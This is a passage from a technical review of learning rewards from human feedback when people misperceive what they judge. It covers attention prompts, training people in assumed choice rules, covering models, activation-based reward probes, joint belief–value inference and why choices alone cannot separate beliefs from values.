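In a study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task with and without the edited estimate, and with and without explanations. The edited estimate and the explanations both improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. People found questions with explanations easier, and their reported workload fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. However, they didn't significantly prefer these questions, and some wanted to balance all the goals themselves.

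As in the earlier study, the robot had the correct diagnosis. The flawed demonstrations came from a simulated person, and the researchers told participants which four goals to pursue. The results therefore show that real people can answer such questions about assigned goals, but not how well the whole procedure works with people's own demonstrations and values.

Keeping people's attention narrow also had a drawback in the simulations. When only one feature was underspecified, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. With explanations added, the standard method's performance levelled off below what it reached without them.

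Someone who considers only the distance to a person reveals nothing directly about how much of that distance they would trade for distance from a laptop. The learner also limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the neglected feature grows, the others must shrink even though no answer was evidence for lowering them. Merker and colleagues suggest having the person answering consider more features as the uncertain weights settle, but leave open when to add them and how many.

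### When looking harder doesn't help

Directing people's attention to a feature works only if they can judge it once they look at it. The person with weights of (2, 1, 0) on correctness, brevity and assertive tone believes that answer A has a correctness of 0.62 and answer B 0.76, though the true figures are 0.9 and 0.6. If a chatbot asks them to consider only correctness, they will still prefer B, choosing A 43% of the time.

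A learner that assumes the person attended to correctness and saw it accurately will infer a weight of −0.93 from many choices like this, because $-0.28/0.3 = -0.93$, so the person would seem to dislike correct answers. Without the instruction, the learner could have attributed the choice to tone, and would have given correctness a weight of 1.2. Naming a feature can therefore make the inferred weights worse when the person misperceives that feature.

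When the problem is misperception, people need help with the judgement itself. Lang and Forré cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that AI-written critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they would have missed. Another proposal is to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Such help doesn't always work. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, showing people arguments for both sides didn't improve their overall accuracy.

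### Teaching people the rule the learner assumes

People who see the features accurately may still choose by a different rule from the one the learner assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try to get people to choose by the assumed rule without changing what they value.

The researchers consider two main rules for how people compare short clips of behaviour. Under *partial return*, people add up the reward earned within each clip. Under *regret*, they judge how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best possible ones. In their delivery game, each move earns a reward of −1, each coin earns +1 and reaching the goal earns +50. One clip might show three moves away from the goal that collect three coins, while another shows three moves straight towards it.

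| | Away from the goal, with coins | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | 0 | −3 |
| Extra moves needed later | 6 | 0 |
| Loss compared with the best decisions | 3 | 0 |

The first clip is better by partial return, and the second is better by regret. If someone chooses by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learner may infer from the three coins they turned down that the person dislikes coins.

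The researchers taught every participant the reward, so they could check which rule people's choices followed. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices clearly towards the rule based on the number shown. Each group had about 40 people. This was only a proof of concept, because computing either number requires knowing the reward that the learner is supposed to find.

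Training is more practical. People who learned to calculate either partial return or regret followed the matching rule closely in the same game, with ten people per group. In a new game, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, although the untrained group's choices were already close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

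Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making didn't move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to promote a third rule moved people significantly towards regret instead. Each group had nine or ten people, so these experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

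Closer agreement with a rule doesn't guarantee a better learned reward either. Training people to use partial return in the original game led to a worse learned reward than no training, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling rewards apart under that rule. These methods address the fifth premise, that choices follow perceived value, but they don't correct people's mistakes about what they saw.

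### Belief models that are broad enough

The second strategy is to accept the mistaken judgements and model the beliefs behind them. The completeness theorem gives the conditions under which feedback determines the reward, but it assumes that the developer knows the person's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this assumption with *covering models*. A covering model may use different features from the person's, as long as it can represent every pair of true reward and human feedback that the person's actual belief model can produce.

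One way to guarantee this is a *linear translation*, a fixed matrix $T$ that turns the covering model's features into the person's. It has to do so for both true and believed strengths:

$$f(x) = T\hat{f}(x), \qquad g(o) = T\hat{g}(o).$$

Here $\hat{f}$ and $\hat{g}$ are the covering model's true and believed strengths, $x$ is a behaviour and $o$ is what the person observed. The person's weights then translate too, because

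$$w \cdot f(x) = (T^{\top}w) \cdot \hat{f}(x), \qquad w \cdot g(o) = (T^{\top}w) \cdot \hat{g}(o).$$

The same new weights, $T^{\top}w$, reproduce both the true values and the feedback. In the earlier network, whose two features are the sum and the difference of correctness and brevity, weights of 2 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed correctness and brevity | 0.62 and 0.2 | 0.76 and 0.6 |
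| The same beliefs in the network's features | 0.82 and 0.42 | 1.36 and 0.16 |
| Apparent value | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| True correctness and brevity | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| The same strengths in the network's features | 1.1 and 0.7 | 1.2 and 0 |
| True value | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The learner can fit the weights to the apparent values and then apply those weights to the true strengths, without learning which features the person uses. This works as long as the translation exists, even if nobody writes it down.

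Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model is complete, every reward in it that fits the feedback gives the correct values. But a broader model is at least as ambiguous as the person's own model, so using it can require more varied feedback or more prior knowledge.

In their worked example, a robot hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The person doesn't care which way round the scene is, but the learner treats every arrangement of hand and button as a separate feature. The person also can't see whether things are at the top or the bottom. A reward could therefore add a bonus for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image without changing any of the feedback. Allowing only rewards that treat such arrangements alike removes this ambiguity.

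### A reward probe trained on what people saw

Writing a covering model by hand would be hard for anything as complicated as a chatbot's answers. Lang and Forré propose using the activations (internal numbers) of large AI models as the covering model's features. Sparse autoencoders turn activations into features that people can name, which makes it plausible that a linear translation to the person's features exists.

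The proposal has three steps:

1. One model reads only what the person saw and imitates the person's understanding of it. Its activations stand for the person's beliefs.
2. The developer fits a *linear reward probe*, a single weight for each activation, to predict the person's feedback from these activations.
3. The developer attaches the same probe to a capable model that reads everything the AI did. The output is the estimated true value and can serve as the reward for training.

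Suppose the person praised a robot for grasping a ball when its hand was only hovering in front of the ball. The first model should represent a grasped ball, so the probe learns that grasping is good. The second model represents the hand's real position, so with that model the probe can assign no reward to the hovering.

The whole proposal depends on the imitation in the first step, which Lang and Forré call its most speculative part. They suggest three ways to produce the imitation.

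The simplest approach is to use the same capable model for both roles but restrict its first input to what the person saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that while the reward model learns from the person's feedback, it doesn't receive details that were hidden from them. It works when information is missing from the person's view, such as an error omitted from a log, but fails when the model interprets that view better than the person does. For example, the model may detect a bug in code that the person believed was fine. Lang and Forré therefore recommend the approach mainly for early research.

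A second option is to prompt the model to "think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or to fine-tune it to do so. This may change what the model writes without changing its activations in the same way. Lang and Forré cite research in which a model's activations sometimes revealed whether a statement was true even though its output was false. But they also cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, whose activations could help predict people's brain activity during the same task.

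If the prompt changes only the output, the probe learns from activations that still represent the truth. For the person who confuses tone with correctness, this would bring back the uncorrected weights of (1.2, 1, 0.8).

The third option is to imitate the person with an earlier version of the model, saved partway through training, in the hope that a less capable model has the same blind spots. But an early version might miss things that any person would notice, and still not be misled by a confident tone as a person might be. It might also represent correctness with a different pattern of activations than the final model does, so that no single translation would work for both.

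Even with a perfect imitation, other conditions must be met. The capable model has to represent the truth about every feature the person cares about, including those the person can't judge. The observations also have to include cases where people notice each kind of flaw. If a model has 4,096 activations that can all vary independently, and the developer has no prior knowledge of the weights, the theory requires at least 4,096 suitably varied ratings. Comparisons add another difficulty, because models built on activations generally aren't balanced.

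The probe also loses much of the benefit of named features. Its weights are on activations, so a developer who wanted to read or edit them would first have to translate them into named features.

Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated people whose beliefs are known, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly. Researchers could then compare the probe with ordinary RLHF while varying how much the person can see. They could also test the imitation separately by training a sparse autoencoder on the capable model and checking whether the autoencoder's named features match what people believe when applied to the imitating model.

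### Inferring beliefs and weights together

The third strategy treats the beliefs as unknown too. The learner considers combinations of weights $w$ and beliefs $b$, and updates the probability of each combination by how well it explains the feedback:

$$P(w, b \mid \text{feedback}) \propto P(\text{feedback} \mid w, b)\, P(w)\, P(b).$$

An early example is a 2020 method by Ze Gong and Yu Zhang, which estimates a person's reward together with their beliefs about how the environment works. Shaheen, West and Zhang write in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* that this work showed that ignoring false beliefs can lead a learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants. For example, if people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, the learner may conclude that they like long routes.

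Such methods assume that people's beliefs about the environment shape their feedback. Shaheen and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them undergraduates. Participants helped plan a character's route to a cookie past a series of cliffs, but never saw the character make the journey. The researchers told half of them that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery, but kept the goal the same for everyone.

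Participants then rated how likely the character was to slip on a route along the edge, and gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between routes, dragged points to correct a route, and placed obstacles to interrupt one. The researchers measured how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground.

The message changed both people's beliefs and their feedback. Among people who had seen pictures of grassy ground, those told it was stable rated the risk 1.3 standard deviations lower than those told it was slippery. Among people who had seen ice, the difference was 0.9. In both settings, the message shifted the feedback by about one standard deviation. The effect didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so a developer probably can't avoid the problem by collecting corrections instead of comparisons.

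The change in rated risk accounted for a little over half of the effect on feedback in the grassy setting and about a third in the icy one. The rest may be because a single question did not capture everything people believed, or because some people followed the message without being convinced by it. These shares are less certain than the overall effect because the researchers randomised the message and not the beliefs.

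The trial used a simple game and a blunt message about danger, and didn't involve recovering anyone's reward. It supports including beliefs in the model, but doesn't show that a learner can infer those beliefs from feedback.

### What choices can't settle

In the cliff game, choices alone may not be enough to separate a person's values from their beliefs. If someone takes the edge route only when it saves more than 10 steps, the learner can infer that they treat the edge as being as bad as 10 extra steps, but many combinations of values and beliefs would explain this.

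| Believed chance of slipping | Cost of a fall, in steps | Dislike of the edge itself, in steps | Apparent cost of the edge route | Cost if the real chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

All three people make the same choices on every such map. If the real chance of slipping is 5% and the edge route saves 8 steps, a robot should take it for the first person but not for the other two. However many more choices of this kind the robot observed, it could not tell which person it was working for.

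Biases raise the same difficulty, because the learner also has to know how people turn values into choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with weights of (2, 1, 0) and a temperature of 1 has the same choice probabilities as someone with weights of (−2, −1, 0) and a temperature of −1. The second person has the opposite values but tends to choose what they value less. Every learner described so far rules out the second person by assumption, because no set of choices could distinguish the two people.

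Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't work out people's values just by preferring the simplest explanation of their choices. In the example with the reversed signs, "chooses the best" and "chooses the worst" are about equally simple rules, so the learner can't use simplicity to decide between them. It also needs some assumption about how people's choices relate to their values, and it can't get that assumption from the choices themselves.

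### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe. Asking the three people how likely they think a slip is would distinguish them immediately. For chatbot answers, a developer could ask people how correct they think each answer is and fit the weights to those ratings. With enough varied pairs, the person who believes A's correctness is 0.62 and B's is 0.76 would then get a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on tone.

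This requires people to report their beliefs accurately. Random errors in their reports would shrink the weights, just as errors in a scorer do. Asking people about their beliefs may also change their judgements, as may have happened to the people in the study by Hosking and colleagues who checked outputs for errors before rating them. One precaution is to collect beliefs and choices from different people, but this works only if the two groups make similar mistakes.

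A developer can also change the beliefs of randomly chosen people, as Shaheen and colleagues did. Suppose half the judges learn how correct each answer is. If the weight on tone falls from 0.8 to 0 in that group, tone mattered only because people took it as a sign of correctness. If it stays at 0.8, they like an assertive tone for its own sake. The test assumes that people accept the information and that it doesn't change their values. These assumptions may not hold. For example, the crash video in Dandekar and colleagues' experiment may have made people care more about safety as well as think less of the car.

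Another approach is to learn the weights where people's beliefs are reliable and apply them elsewhere. Lang and Forré suggest a version of this for their probe, training it only on cases where the imitation matches people's beliefs. For example, a learner could estimate how much someone dislikes bugs from short programs with obvious bugs, then apply that weight to long programs the person can't check. But it can't learn a weight for a flaw that never appears in the easy cases, and people may make different trade-offs in a short exercise than in software that runs a hospital.

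Other measurements help less. Response times can indicate how large a difference seemed to the person, and people's statements about which features mattered can show that they don't value tone, even when tone has misled them about correctness.

Without extra data, the developer has to assume part of the answer. In the cliff example, knowing that a fall is as bad as 100 steps would rule out the second person, but it wouldn't distinguish the first, who overestimates the danger, from the third, who dislikes edges. To tell those two apart, the developer would also have to assume that nobody minds walking near an edge when they feel safe. The resulting model will fit the person's choices equally well whether or not this assumption is true.
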